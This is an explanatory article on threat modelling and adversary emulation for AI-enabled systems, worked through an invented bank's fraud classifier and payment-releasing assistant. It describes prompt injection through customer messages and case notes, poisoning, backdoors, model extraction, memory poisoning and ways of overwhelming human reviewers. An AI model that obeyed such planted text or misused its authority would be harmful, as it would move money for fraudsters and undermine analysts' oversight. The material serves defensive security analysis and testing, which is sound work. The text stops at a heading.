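# Threat modelling and adversary emulation for AI-enabled systems: choosing attack scenarios by risk and impact

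## AI-enabled systems and the vocabulary of security testing

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, before an attack happens, how someone could attack a system and what harm would follow. Adversary emulation is a security test in which an authorised team reproduces the documented behaviour of a particular attacker, or type of attacker, to see whether the defences stop or detect it. Both practices began with ordinary computer networks. Organisations have since added machine-learning models to those networks to score payments, answer customers and sort alarms, and an attacker can sometimes misuse such a model without breaking into anything. The conceivable attacks now far outnumber the tests any organisation can afford, so organisations have to choose which attacks to test. Threat modelling provides the candidates and the reasons for preferring some of them. Adversary emulation is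 one demanding way to test the few that are chosen.

### The system and its ordinary parts

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) defines an AI-enabled system as one in which learned models materially influence behaviour that affects operational outcomes. A shop whose model sets prices overnight has such a system, but a shop that only runs a model once a year to draw charts for a management meeting does not, because the model's influence is not material. The system includes the model and the software, data and people around it.

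A hypothetical bank uses an AI system to detect fraud. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, scores every payment and holds the suspicious ones. Analysts investigate the held payments and record a verdict, and the bank retrains the classifier on those verdicts every month. The bank also runs an assistant on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The assistant reads customer messages and case notes, and it is allowed to release held payments of up to €10,000 without an analyst.

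Only two components of this system are models. The rest are familiar: staff accounts, the interface that receives payments, the database of verdicts, and the cloud storage that holds the classifier file. Allahbakhsh and colleagues include all such parts in the test, because an attacker who compromises them may also compromise the AI-enabled system. An attacker with the right cloud password can copy or replace the classifier without knowing how it works. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that many AI systems face conventional attacks on their underlying platforms, but leave those attacks to other taxonomies. A bank that relied only on their taxonomy would therefore miss the stolen password.

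Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. They draw on a review of papers about red teams, groups authorised to attack a system as an adversary would. The review covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, and the AI papers did not report scanning for ordinary vulnerabilities or exploiting them. The divide may be narrower in practice, because the review covered only publications and commercial teams publish little of what they do.

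Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. This objection has some weight for concerns such as a chatbot's effect on a user's mental health, which conventional security testing never had to consider. It has much less weight for the hypothetical bank, which loses the money whether an attacker steals a password or fools a model.

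### Attacks on the learned parts

Evasion means shaping an input so that a model misjudges it. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" to get a message past a filter without changing the filter itself. Poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from. If the same spammer opens hundreds of mailboxes and marks the spam as legitimate, the next version of the filter will tend to let it through. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. The evader therefore has to succeed with each new message, whereas a poisoned model can stay wrong until someone cleans the data and trains it again. Poisoning now also includes corrupting documents that a finished model looks up while it works, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues call retrieval poisoning.

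An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or by querying it and training a new model on the answers. Specialists call the second method model extraction. An insurer, for example, could request thousands of quotes from a rival's website and use them to train its own pricing model. Extraction of training data targets the records from which the model learned. A phone keyboard that had learned from other people's messages might complete "my card number is" with somebody's real number. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers reported a flaw of this type to OpenAI, which patched it, and that Google later released models with the same flaw.

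Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the model, and indirect when the attacker puts it in a document, web page or email that the model later reads. For example, a job applicant might use indirect injection by adding a line in white type to a CV, telling any software that reads it to recommend the candidate.

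SQL injection, an older attack in which the attacker types database commands into a web form, looks similar to prompt injection. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that no such remedy is likely for prompt injection, because the attack exploits the model's ability to follow ordinary language, which is why people buy the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues are more guarded. They point to methods that separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and they call this separation fragile and hard to verify when a task runs over many steps, but they do not call it impossible. On either view, one failed injection attempt is weak evidence that the next will fail.

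### One attack and five tests

Suppose the invented bank has held a fraudster's payment. The fraudster writes to customer service and includes a line meant for the assistant, saying that an analyst has cleared the case and the payment should go out. The bank could examine its exposure to this attack in several ways, which differ in what they prove.

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest kind of security test. An automated tool sends known injection phrases to the assistant and flags those that draw an odd reply. It may also warn about out-of-date software on the message server. NIST (2008) distinguishes scanning, which looks for potential vulnerabilities, from techniques that confirm they exist. The scan therefore gives the bank a list of possible vulnerabilities but doesn't show that any of them would let an attacker move money.

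A penetration test is meant to produce that proof. The University at Albany's glossary (2019) describes authorised evaluators who mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Here a tester writes the message, rewords it until the assistant releases a dummy payment, and records each step so that the bank's engineers can repeat it. For AI-enabled systems, Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a model's mistake as penetration only if an attacker could feasibly have induced it and it defeats an operational objective, an outcome that the system must preserve even under attack. If the assistant releases the wrong payment without anyone manipulating it, that is a quality problem for another team to handle.

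In a red-team exercise, the testers receive a goal and choose their own route. NIST's glossary describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The goal might be to get a held payment out of the invented bank unnoticed. The team could use the planted message, but will drop it if an analyst's password turns out to be easier to steal. Because the fraud desk does not know about the exercise, the bank also learns whether its staff notice the attack and how they respond.

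An adversary simulation makes the planted-message attack look like the work of real criminals, using whatever techniques succeed at this particular bank, whether or not any known group uses them. This follows the distinction that a security firm's red-team lead makes in NVISO's *What's in a name?* (2020).

Adversary emulation starts from evidence about the attacker. If investigators have documented how a fraud group opens its accounts, words its messages and spaces its attempts, a team testing a bank does the same, including the group's clumsy habits, and leaves out cleverer tricks that the group has never shown. The test shows only whether the bank would stop this group. Because the steps are written down beforehand, the team can run them unchanged after the bank alters its defences. An emulation plan therefore makes red teaming "a repeatable measurement", in the words of *Research Methodologies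 for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026). *Bounty Hunter* (2025), which presents software for automating such attacks, notes that researchers and vendors use emulation in the same way to compare security products.

Emulation requires a documented attack to copy, so for a new kind of target, such as an assistant with authority over payments, simulation may be the only option. Some schemes combine the two. NVISO classes most of a TIBER test, a European form of intelligence-led testing for financial firms, as emulation, but the Belgian and Dutch versions allow a "scenario X" in which the testers may invent an attack.

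Practitioners use these terms inconsistently. NVISO concedes that many people use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines red teaming as work done without known threat intelligence and contrasts it with emulation. Sinha and colleagues, however, treat the emulation of adversaries as the defining feature of red teaming. The meaning of "red teaming" has changed further with AI. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traced the term from Cold War military exercises to cybersecurity and then to AI, where it often meant only getting a chatbot to behave badly. A contract for "AI red-teaming" could therefore cover almost any of the tests above. A buyer will learn more from asking what evidence the attacker's behaviour is based on, and whether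 the defenders will know that the test is running, than from the label.

### Threat models and the four questions

The bank cannot decide from these tests alone which attack deserves the effort. It also needs a threat model, a written account of what it is protecting, from whom, what access and abilities the attacker has, and which routes an attack could take. Allahbakhsh and colleagues show why the threat model must state the attacker's access. Altering an AI model's internal parameters is a valid attack if the adversary already has access to where the organisation stores its models. If the threat model gives the attacker only an outside user's access, a test that starts with altered parameters does not show what that attacker could do.

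The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by 15 practitioners, describes the activity as analysing representations of a system, such as diagrams, to bring out concerns about security and privacy. Much current practice hangs on four questions, given here in the wording of Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*:

1. What are we working on?
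2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack defends nearly every word of the questions. He prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team focused on what it can still change, instead of reopening everything already built. "What can go wrong?" avoids a dispute over what counts as a threat. The third question covers more than repairs, since an organisation may also accept a risk, pass it to someone else or remove the feature that creates it. The invented bank, for instance, could lower the €10,000 limit instead of trying to make the assistant immune to planted text. Shostack, who helped to write the Manifesto, accepts that its question about whether the team did a "good enough" job suits beginners, but he thinks it distracts from the long view.

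Shostack's advice that each team should model its own part can miss a failure at the invented bank, where the classifier can correctly hold a payment and the assistant can then release it. Engineers who looked only at the classifier would find nothing wrong. Sinha and colleagues warn that individually secure components can be vulnerable in combination. Shostack acknowledges this concern but answers that the wider the view, the smaller the share of the analysis that anyone can act on. The classifier and assistant teams can address both concerns with modest extra work by jointly modelling the point where one system hands over to the other.

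Each answer to the second question is an attack scenario, a sequence of steps by which a named adversary causes a named harm through a named route. "Someone might hack the AI" is not a scenario because it names none of these. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want a test scenario to specify what the adversary can do, the system's initial state, the input or manipulation, and the expected effect. The testers then record what the system did and which objective failed. The invented bank is considering four scenarios, and its threat model will have to supply the adversaries and steps.

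| Scenario | What happens | Class of attack | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraudsters probe the classifier and shape payments to pass | Evasion | Ordinary payments |
| B | Text planted in a customer message makes the assistant release held payments | Prompt injection | Customer messages |
| C | False verdicts slowly corrupt the training data | Poisoning | Analysts' verdicts and the monthly retraining |
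| D | Stolen cloud credentials expose the model and customer data | Conventional intrusion, leading to model theft and loss of data | Cloud accounts |

The fraudsters in A need only what any customer has. They send payments, see which ones the bank holds, and adjust. In B, the assistant does only what the bank has authorised it to do, but does it for the wrong person. Security researchers have long called this kind of program a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate powers. C is slow because each false verdict can't affect the classifier until the next retraining. D requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it could directly give a thief the model and the customer records that extraction attacks try to reconstruct from a model's answers.

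## What there is to lose: assets and operational objectives

The invented bank has four attack scenarios but has not agreed on what it would lose in each. Practitioners disagree about how to work this out. Many start with assets, meaning anything whose loss, theft, corruption or unavailability would hurt the organisation or its users. Others start with the system's operational objectives. The starting point affects which harms a team notices, and therefore which attacks it considers testing.

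### Assets as a starting point

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) argues that starting from a catalogue of known attacks, rather than from assets and objectives, doesn't scale. The team has to check its system against each attack, and every new one obliges it to study the whole product again, including parts that a supplier built and the team cannot inspect. If the team analyses its assets once, it can reuse the result when the next attack appears. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also advises starting with assets, partly because doing so makes a team decide early what its system must never do.

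Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, quotes a more practical argument from Gunnar Peterson, who reviewed his book. Peterson says that in a bank or a healthcare company, people outside the software team can talk about accounts and confidential data, and the resulting threats are easier to connect to business harm. Shostack disagrees, using a retail bank as his example. Money moves between accounts only in the general ledger, but nearly every system the bank has deployed can reach the ledger, including tax calculators that one might expect only to read it. A team that starts from the ledger and lists every route to the money ends up with a model of the software, and it takes more effort because the team also needs people who can explain the business processes.

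Shostack also objects that a list of assets contains no method for finding threats. Beginners may not even be able to write the list. Microsoft's *the trouble with threat modeling* (2007) gives the example of asking a team which assets a graphics library has, and predicts that anyone but a security expert would get stuck. Shostack accepts that assets help link threats to business impact, but in his experience they come up after a team has found a software problem and has to discuss the risk. He concludes that people who know the software should start with it.

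The word "asset" causes some of the trouble. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Assets, Again* separates three meanings: things the defender wants to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to either. Lists based on each meaning can differ a good deal. After the SolarWinds hack of US government networks, the press worried about nuclear secrets and vaccine data. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The Asset Trap* offers a different guess, the keys that sign outgoing email, which would let the attackers forge messages from officials. Few organisations would have had those keys on their list. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list stepping stones as assets too. A thief who wants encrypted customer records must be able to read both the records and the key, so the key goes on the list even though it has no value of its own.

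### From a drawing to a list of threats

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, present a web tool called ThreatFinderAI that supplies the method Shostack found missing. It takes the user through seven steps:

1. State the system's business purpose, one key asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
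2. Draw the architecture, including the stages before deployment. A team that uses a ready-made model still has to draw the collection of its training data.
3. Extract the assets from the drawing. The tool can do this automatically because each of its 72 symbols for AI assets carries a machine-readable label.
4. Look up threats to those assets in catalogues from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, the security foundation OWASP and the research organisation MITRE.
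5. Decide which threats apply, beginning with those that affect the key asset.
6. Choose technical or organisational controls.
7. If the organisation wants a risk assessment, estimate the losses that could still occur with the controls in place.

To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts first modelled a real healthcare data platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven other people, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one software graduate and a pharmacist. The participants' usability scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged about 62, which the paper calls acceptable.

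These results are encouraging but weak. The tool's library of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found, so the participants only had to recognise the relevant ones in a list. Someone who ticked every entry would have found them all, and the paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats each participant kept. No comparable group worked without the tool. The paper attributes the data scientists' success to their knowledge of AI. The pharmacist, who had little or none, struggled to identify the assets.

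The same paper describes a legal advice firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The firm named customer data as its key asset and confidentiality as the property to protect. It judged the accuracy of the letters less critical because an adviser would check each one by hand. The tool found ten assets in the drawing and displayed the four relevant to confidentiality. It suggested six threats to customer information, and three remained after the system's architect excluded those that arise during model development. Theft from the existing customer database predated the project. The two new threats were customer data leaking through the text sent to the model and sensitive or copyrighted material appearing in its answers.

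The tool narrowed the list quickly, but the result depended on the choices in step 1. If the invented bank had entered "customer data" and "confidentiality", the tool would have directed it to scenario D, the stolen cloud credentials. Scenario B, in which planted text releases a held payment, need not reveal any data. The law firm also assumed that its adviser would catch bad letters, but a misleading draft could influence the adviser too.

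### Working up from vulnerabilities

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel call their method bottom-up. The team goes through the vulnerabilities it already knows about and records whether each would let an attacker read, alter, or only contribute to each asset. Contributing means adding new data without seeing or changing the rest. It matters especially for systems that learn, because anyone whose data might end up in the next round of training can do this.

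Separately, the team lists the abilities that each known attack requires. An attack is in scope if the team has recorded at least one way for an attacker to gain each ability on the list. Otherwise, the team rules the attack out and records why.

Their main example is a backdoor in a filter that blocks extremist adverts. The attacker adds images with a faint pattern and the label "harmless" to the filter's training data, then later puts the same pattern on extremist adverts so that the filter lets them through. The attacker must be able to contribute training data and to modify the adverts that the filter will check. An attacker who can't afford advertising space therefore fails, however badly he corrupts the training data. At the invented bank, a fraudster already controls the details of his own payments. He would also need analysts to label payments that carry his chosen pattern as legitimate,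 so the backdoor is in scope only if he can deceive or bribe an analyst.

The method also covers components that a team buys. If the bank's language model comes from a supplier, the bank can't examine how it was trained, but it can write down what an attacker might have done to the model before delivery. It can also record its reasons for thinking so, such as records of the model's origin, the supplier's reputation and the amount of outside research on the model. The result is a list of reasoned judgements without numbers, although the paper calls this quantifying assumptions. The list is still useful because checking whether an old reason holds takes less work than repeating the analysis.

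The published matching procedure is weak in one respect: it pools the abilities of all attackers. A team using it could judge the bank's backdoor feasible because an outsider controls the payments and a dishonest analyst controls the verdicts, even if the two are not working together. The paper tells teams to distinguish between attackers when they record abilities. The bank should also keep them separate during matching, unless it has reason to expect collusion.

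ThreatFinderAI suits a team that needs candidate threats and has little security knowledge, while the Intel method suits one that already has a security analysis and wants to know which AI attacks its known weaknesses make possible. There is less evidence for the Intel method, since no users tried it. Its one case study, of a company's document-search assistant, concluded that carefully worded prompts might get past the assistant's safety filter, which any list of prompt attacks would also have suggested. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining their approach with attack catalogues when a team can see enough of the system to use the catalogues.

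### Assets missing from ordinary inventories

Both methods depend on a good list of assets. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) gives a typical technical inventory of passwords and keys, datasets, models, source code, interfaces, databases and servers. The invented bank has all of these, but it also depends on several things that the inventory leaves out or includes only as part of a broader entry.

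Training labels, here the analysts' verdicts, are an example. They would normally count as part of a dataset, but an attacker can falsify a verdict and leave every payment record accurate. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also list a model's validation results, because these show an attacker what the model handles badly. Microsoft adds the integrity of the instructions given to a model and of the actions it takes, along with users' safety and their trust in the system. It says teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust, and that failures there do the most lasting damage, but it offers no figures for this.

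A model's authority to act is also an asset. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to establish what a model can do directly, what it can recommend or suppress, which records it can change, and what people are likely to accept from it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) names two assets that a model's supervisors need and could lose: the ability to understand what the system is doing (epistemic access) and the ability to intervene (causal power).

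For the invented bank, the list might look like this:

| Asset | Harm if an attacker steals, corrupts or misuses it | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' and the bank's money | Fraudsters keep it | A, B, C |
| Customer records | Thieves sell them or use them for further fraud | D |
| Classifier file | A thief can search in private for payments that will pass | D |
| Analysts' verdicts | The next retraining teaches the classifier to pass fraud | C |
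| Classifier's validation results | They show which kinds of fraud it misses | D |
| Assistant's instructions | The assistant follows a fraudster's text instead | B |
| Assistant's authority to release up to €10,000 | The assistant uses it for the wrong person | B |
| Analysts' understanding of a case and power to stop a payment | Fraud goes through with an analyst's approval | B, C |
| Customers' trust | Customers ignore genuine fraud warnings, or leave | All |

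### Beginning with what the system must do

Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that even a careful list of resources can miss the failure that matters. They describe an AI assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alarms. An attacker plants text on a web page, and the assistant later reads it and marks a serious intrusion as harmless. The attacker has stolen no password and altered no server or model, so a check of those assets would find nothing wrong.

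Someone who favours listing assets can answer that the list was too short. In *System Security*, Winstead, Chan and Willett count as an asset a system's ability to deliver what it should, with only the intended behaviour. Under that definition, the attacker has damaged an asset. This answer is sound, but a team that lists "correct behaviour of the assistant" still has to say what correct behaviour is, and that description is an operational objective.

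Starting from what there is to lose is an older idea than current AI systems. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, moved the focus of security analysis from the threat to the wider system structure that lets a threat cause a loss. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use a definition of penetration with a similar basis. To penetrate an AI-enabled system is to feasibly induce AI-governed behaviour that violates at least one operational objective, under an explicit threat model. AI-governed behaviour means anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, including actions that follow from the model's output.

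The explicit threat model and the word "feasibly" limit a test to the access the attacker really has, and "induce" excludes mistakes the system would have made anyway. The paper sets no minimum success rate for an attack, and suggests that a low rate may be enough where the consequences are severe.

The condition about AI-governed behaviour is harder to defend. In scenario D, a thief uses stolen cloud credentials to copy customer records, and no model behaves differently as a result. Read literally, the definition excludes this theft. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say it covers conventional break-ins because these can induce "security-relevant behavior or state changes", but the definition itself doesn't mention state changes. They also want conventional testing to continue, so the gap is more in their wording than in their advice. The gap is still a good reason for the bank to keep its asset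 list alongside its objectives.

The last condition makes the result depend on whoever writes the objectives. If an organisation leaves out an objective, it will not recognise when that objective is violated. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are hard to specify because they depend on context and partly on values. A false alarm rate that one workflow can tolerate may be unacceptable in another.

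### A testable objective for the bank

A tester can't use "the assistant should be safe" as an objective, because two people could watch the same test and disagree about whether the assistant met it. The invented bank replaces it with "the bank releases no held payment based on text supplied by the payer."

The payment system records each release, so nobody has to interpret the assistant's tone or intentions. Text supplied by the payer includes messages, attachments, the payment's reference line and anything staff have copied from these into the case notes. "On the strength of" means that the payment would have stayed on hold without the text, which testers can check by running the same case with and without the text. The assistant may still act on the bank's own records or on a verdict that an analyst has entered in the case system, but not on a customer's claim that such a verdict exists.

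This objective delays honest customers whose only evidence is a written explanation, because someone has to confirm it in another way. The bank may decide that the delay is worth it, but the fraud team shouldn't make that decision without the people who handle complaints.

This objective doesn't cover the classifier. No fraud classifier catches everything, so a rule that it must never pass a fraudulent payment would be impossible to meet. Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow objectives to take the form of thresholds, which suits scenarios A and C better. The bank could set a maximum share of fraud that the classifier may miss while fraudsters adapt their payments, and require each retrained version to stay within it.

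### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the bank has released her payment, and nobody provoked the error. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. It isn't penetration under the definition, because there is no attacker. Microsoft would still include it in the threat model, since it wants teams to consider accidents and users' overreliance on wrong answers as well as attacks.

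If a fraudster finds a question that reliably produces the false confirmation and shows the answer to a shopkeeper to obtain goods, there is now an attacker with a workable method. The bank's objective still holds, because it concerns releases and the bank has released nothing. The bank would have to add an objective about what the assistant may tell people before a test could count this as a success for the attacker.

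In another case, planted text causes the assistant to attempt a payment of more than €10,000, but the payment system blocks it because it exceeds the limit. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this a behavioural susceptibility, meaning that the attacker has influenced the system but not yet violated an objective. The bank would be unwise to treat the result as a pass, since the same text might well work on a smaller payment. If the limit were a setting that some branches had switched off, the finding would instead be a conditional penetration, the paper's term for a violation that occurs only in certain configurations.

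The hardest case is an attack in which everything the assistant writes is true. A fraudster plants text in a message that makes the assistant open its case summary with the customer's long, blameless history and mention only at the end that the payment came from a new phone. An analyst with a long queue reads the first lines and releases the payment. A test that only checked whether the assistant's statements were true would not detect the attack.

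Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count this as an indirect violation if the summary materially contributed to the analyst's decision. This is hard to establish because the analyst might have released the payment anyway. Testers would need to show comparable analysts a summary written without the planted text, and the paper lists methods for measuring this kind of influence among its open research problems. The definition is even less helpful if the fraudster plants no instructions but tells a convincing lie, which the assistant summarises faithfully. In that case the assistant has done its job, and the fraudster has deceived the analyst much as he might have by telephone.

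The analyst in these cases could always stop the payment, but she could no longer see clearly what she was approving. An extra confirmation button would not solve that problem. Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect human approval to work better when the person sees independent evidence and its source, and has the time and authority to disagree. At the invented bank, that would mean showing analysts the raw payment data beside the assistant's summary and giving them enough time to read both.

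## How an attacker could reach the system: exposure, defences and attack paths

The invented bank has a list of assets and a testable objective of never releasing a held payment based on text supplied by the payer. It still has to find out how such text could reach the assistant, and which other routes lead to the bank's models. Security teams usually begin by drawing a diagram of the system.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

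A data-flow diagram shows where information comes from, which programs handle it and where it ends up. By convention, rectangles stand for people and outside systems, circles for running programs, pairs of parallel lines for stored data, and arrows for data moving between them. The team then draws a dashed line, called a trust boundary, wherever data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. At the invented bank, one boundary separates customers from the message server, because a customer can write anything in a message.

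The drawing also gives the team a fixed route. Shostack + Friends' *Focus on high priority threats(?)* warns that teams in a hurry rank the threats that come to mind first and stop looking once they have a few serious ones. A team that must follow every arrow is less likely to do this.

An attacker can reach the model through the bank's case notes, even though a conventional diagram would put them on the trusted side because they sit in the bank's own database. Before the assistant answers a message, a program assembles its prompt, the text that the language model will read, from the bank's instructions, the new message, the case notes and the payment record. If an analyst has pasted a customer's email into the notes, the email goes into the prompt with them, and a sentence planted in it can influence the model as easily as one in the new message.

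Microsoft calls this assembly process a "first-class security boundary" because assumptions about trust build up unnoticed as a system retrieves, rewrites, stores and reuses text. Drawing the boundary here is also practical, because the bank's software can still identify who wrote which words before assembly, but the model then receives one run of text and cannot reliably distinguish the sources. The bank can therefore label the customer's words as untrusted, or leave some of them out, only before or during assembly, and only if the case notes record where each passage came from.

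Another boundary lies between the model and the payment system, where the model's output becomes an instruction to pay. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, point out that the boundaries in conventional software are relatively static. In an agent, a language model that can use tools such as databases or email, the model's output determines which boundaries a request crosses, and the request can influence that output. The diagram should therefore show every tool the assistant can call, including those it rarely uses.

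### What each attacker can touch

An influence path is a way for an attacker to change a model's behaviour, with or without breaking into anything. Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise testers to map these paths separately for public users, insiders, suppliers and people who are physically present, because each group has different access.

Members of the public can send payments, messages and attachments to the invented bank, which is enough for scenarios A (evasion) and B (planted text). Analysts can also enter verdicts and edit case notes, so a dishonest analyst has a direct route to scenario C (poisoning). The suppliers of the language model and the software around it could deliver products that someone has already tampered with. Physical access matters most for systems with cameras and other sensors, where an attacker can change a sign or the lighting. At the bank, an attacker could still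 hand in a letter at a branch, and the clerk would scan it into the case file that the assistant reads.

The scanned letter is an indirect path because the attacker leaves content for the model to read and never has to interact with the model directly. Testers can easily overlook indirect paths if they only type into the chat window.

The map should also record how much each attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, an attacker can examine the model's internal workings and calculate which inputs will fool it. With black-box access, he can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing what kind of model it is or having some of its training data. The fraudsters in scenario A have black-box access, and the bank tells them little more than whether it held the payment. A former analyst who remembers which details make a payment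 look suspicious has grey-box access. A thief who copies the classifier file has white-box access.

The map needs to show separately what an attacker knows about a model and whether they can change it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a stolen user account that lets a thief read a file, while a stolen administrator's account would also let the thief alter it.

The access an attacker needs also affects how seriously to take a threat. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on systems built around language models, scores the severity of "token wasting", in which an attacker makes a model use up costly computing time. The score is higher in a scenario where the attacker needs no privileges than in one where he needs high privileges.

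### STRIDE applied to the assistant

Once the diagram exists, the team can use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, to look for threats at each point. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security firm Bishop Fox.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the invented bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
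| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster writes from a customer's hijacked email account |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An intruder edits the assistant's instructions |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | Nobody can establish which text led to a release |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone with no right to it | The assistant quotes another customer's case notes |
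| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of long messages stalls the assistant |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one was not given | A customer's text makes the assistant release his payment |

The last row is scenario B, so a team can find the attack using STRIDE. The method also reveals problems that a team focused on prompt injection might miss, such as a missing record of what text the assistant had read before each release. Without that record, the bank could not investigate a fraud or judge a test.

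STRIDE's coverage of attacks on the models themselves is disputed. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, finds that it lacks the scope for attacks on machine learning, including poisoning. This criticism is too strong for poisoning, which is a form of tampering. A team that asked who could alter the stored verdicts would find part of scenario C, but could still miss the analyst who enters false verdicts through the proper screen, because he has permission to enter them. Huang's criticism fits scenario A better. In that scenario, the fraudster uses his own account, alters nothing that belongs to the bank, sees no secret and gains no new powers. He sends a payment that the classifier misjudges, and none of STRIDE's six categories would naturally suggest this attack.

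Another difficulty, according to Bishop Fox, is that STRIDE works through the elements of a diagram, and an agent can be several of them at once: a program, a data store, a data flow and an actor in its own right. The bank's assistant reads notes, may write new ones and sends instructions to the payment system. A team that draws it as a single circle and goes through the six categories once will probably think of it only as a program that receives messages. Shostack + Friends say that STRIDE is very general and may be no better than brainstorming at identifying threats specific to language models.

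### Lists and layers for agents

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) supplies some of the missing prompts. Its current version, 1.1, lists 17 threats to agents, numbered T1 to T17. OWASP released this version in December 2025 to match a new top-ten list for agentic applications, and describes it as a minor update (OWASP, 2025).

Scenario B appears in the list as tool misuse (T2), in which an attacker uses deceptive text to make an agent misuse tools within its authorised permissions. It also fits intent breaking and goal manipulation (T6). Because one scenario can fit several entries, the number of entries that apply to a system is a poor measure of its exposure. Other entries would be new to a team that had used only STRIDE. In overwhelming the human in the loop (T10), an attacker exploits the limits of the people who check the agent's work, for instance by sending the bank's analysts so many complicated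 cases that they start to approve them without reading. In human manipulation (T15), an attacker uses the agent to mislead someone who trusts it.

OWASP provides a series of questions for choosing among the entries, beginning with whether the agent works out its own steps towards a goal and whether it relies on stored memory. If it does rely on stored memory, the team considers memory poisoning (T1). In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker plants false refund policies in the shared memory of a customer-service system, and other agents then act on them. At the invented bank, a fraudster could plant a line in the case notes in January that staff have confirmed his identity, and rely on it in March. A team that examined each message separately would have no reason to connect the January and March messages.

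OWASP's list covers only threats specific to agents and refers readers to other OWASP guides for the rest. It is therefore little help with evasion of the bank's classifier or the stolen cloud password in scenario D. The list supplements a general method such as STRIDE but cannot replace it.

MAESTRO, which Huang introduced through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tries to cover the whole system. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers:

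1. foundation models, the underlying AI models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks, the software for building agents
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability, meaning the tools that monitor the agent
6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the others
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and with one another.

The team lists threats in each layer and then looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. In Huang's example, an intruder breaks into the infrastructure in layer 4 and inserts false data in layer 2, which corrupts the model in layer 1 at its next update. The invented bank has treated the theft of cloud credentials (scenario D) and the corruption of its verdicts (scenario C) separately. Using MAESTRO, it would also consider whether a thief with the stolen credentials could edit the verdicts before the monthly retraining,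 without needing a dishonest analyst.

The strongest published support for MAESTRO comes from its own proponents. Leath and Huang built it into a program called TITO, which reads a system's source code and reports threats. They ran TITO on a representative assistant that could run commands, browse the web, edit files, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. In four of the threats, data crossed a trust boundary unchecked. Each of these looked minor alone, but together they formed a route from a user's message through the model to the database.

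That finding is useful, but Leath and Huang chose the target and compared TITO only with conventional scanners, which look for faults in code. An experienced team using STRIDE and a good diagram might well have traced the same route. MAESTRO's layers are also open to interpretation. In one passage Leath and Huang use layer 4 for an agent's tools, although Huang's original scheme reserves it for infrastructure. OWASP credits MAESTRO with a detailed view of agents but did not adopt it for its own guide, partly because formal methods can deter newcomers. A diagram, one pass with STRIDE and one with the OWASP list would probably find most of what MAESTRO would in a system the size of the invented bank's, provided somebody also asks how the findings combine.

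### Attack trees and the cheapest route

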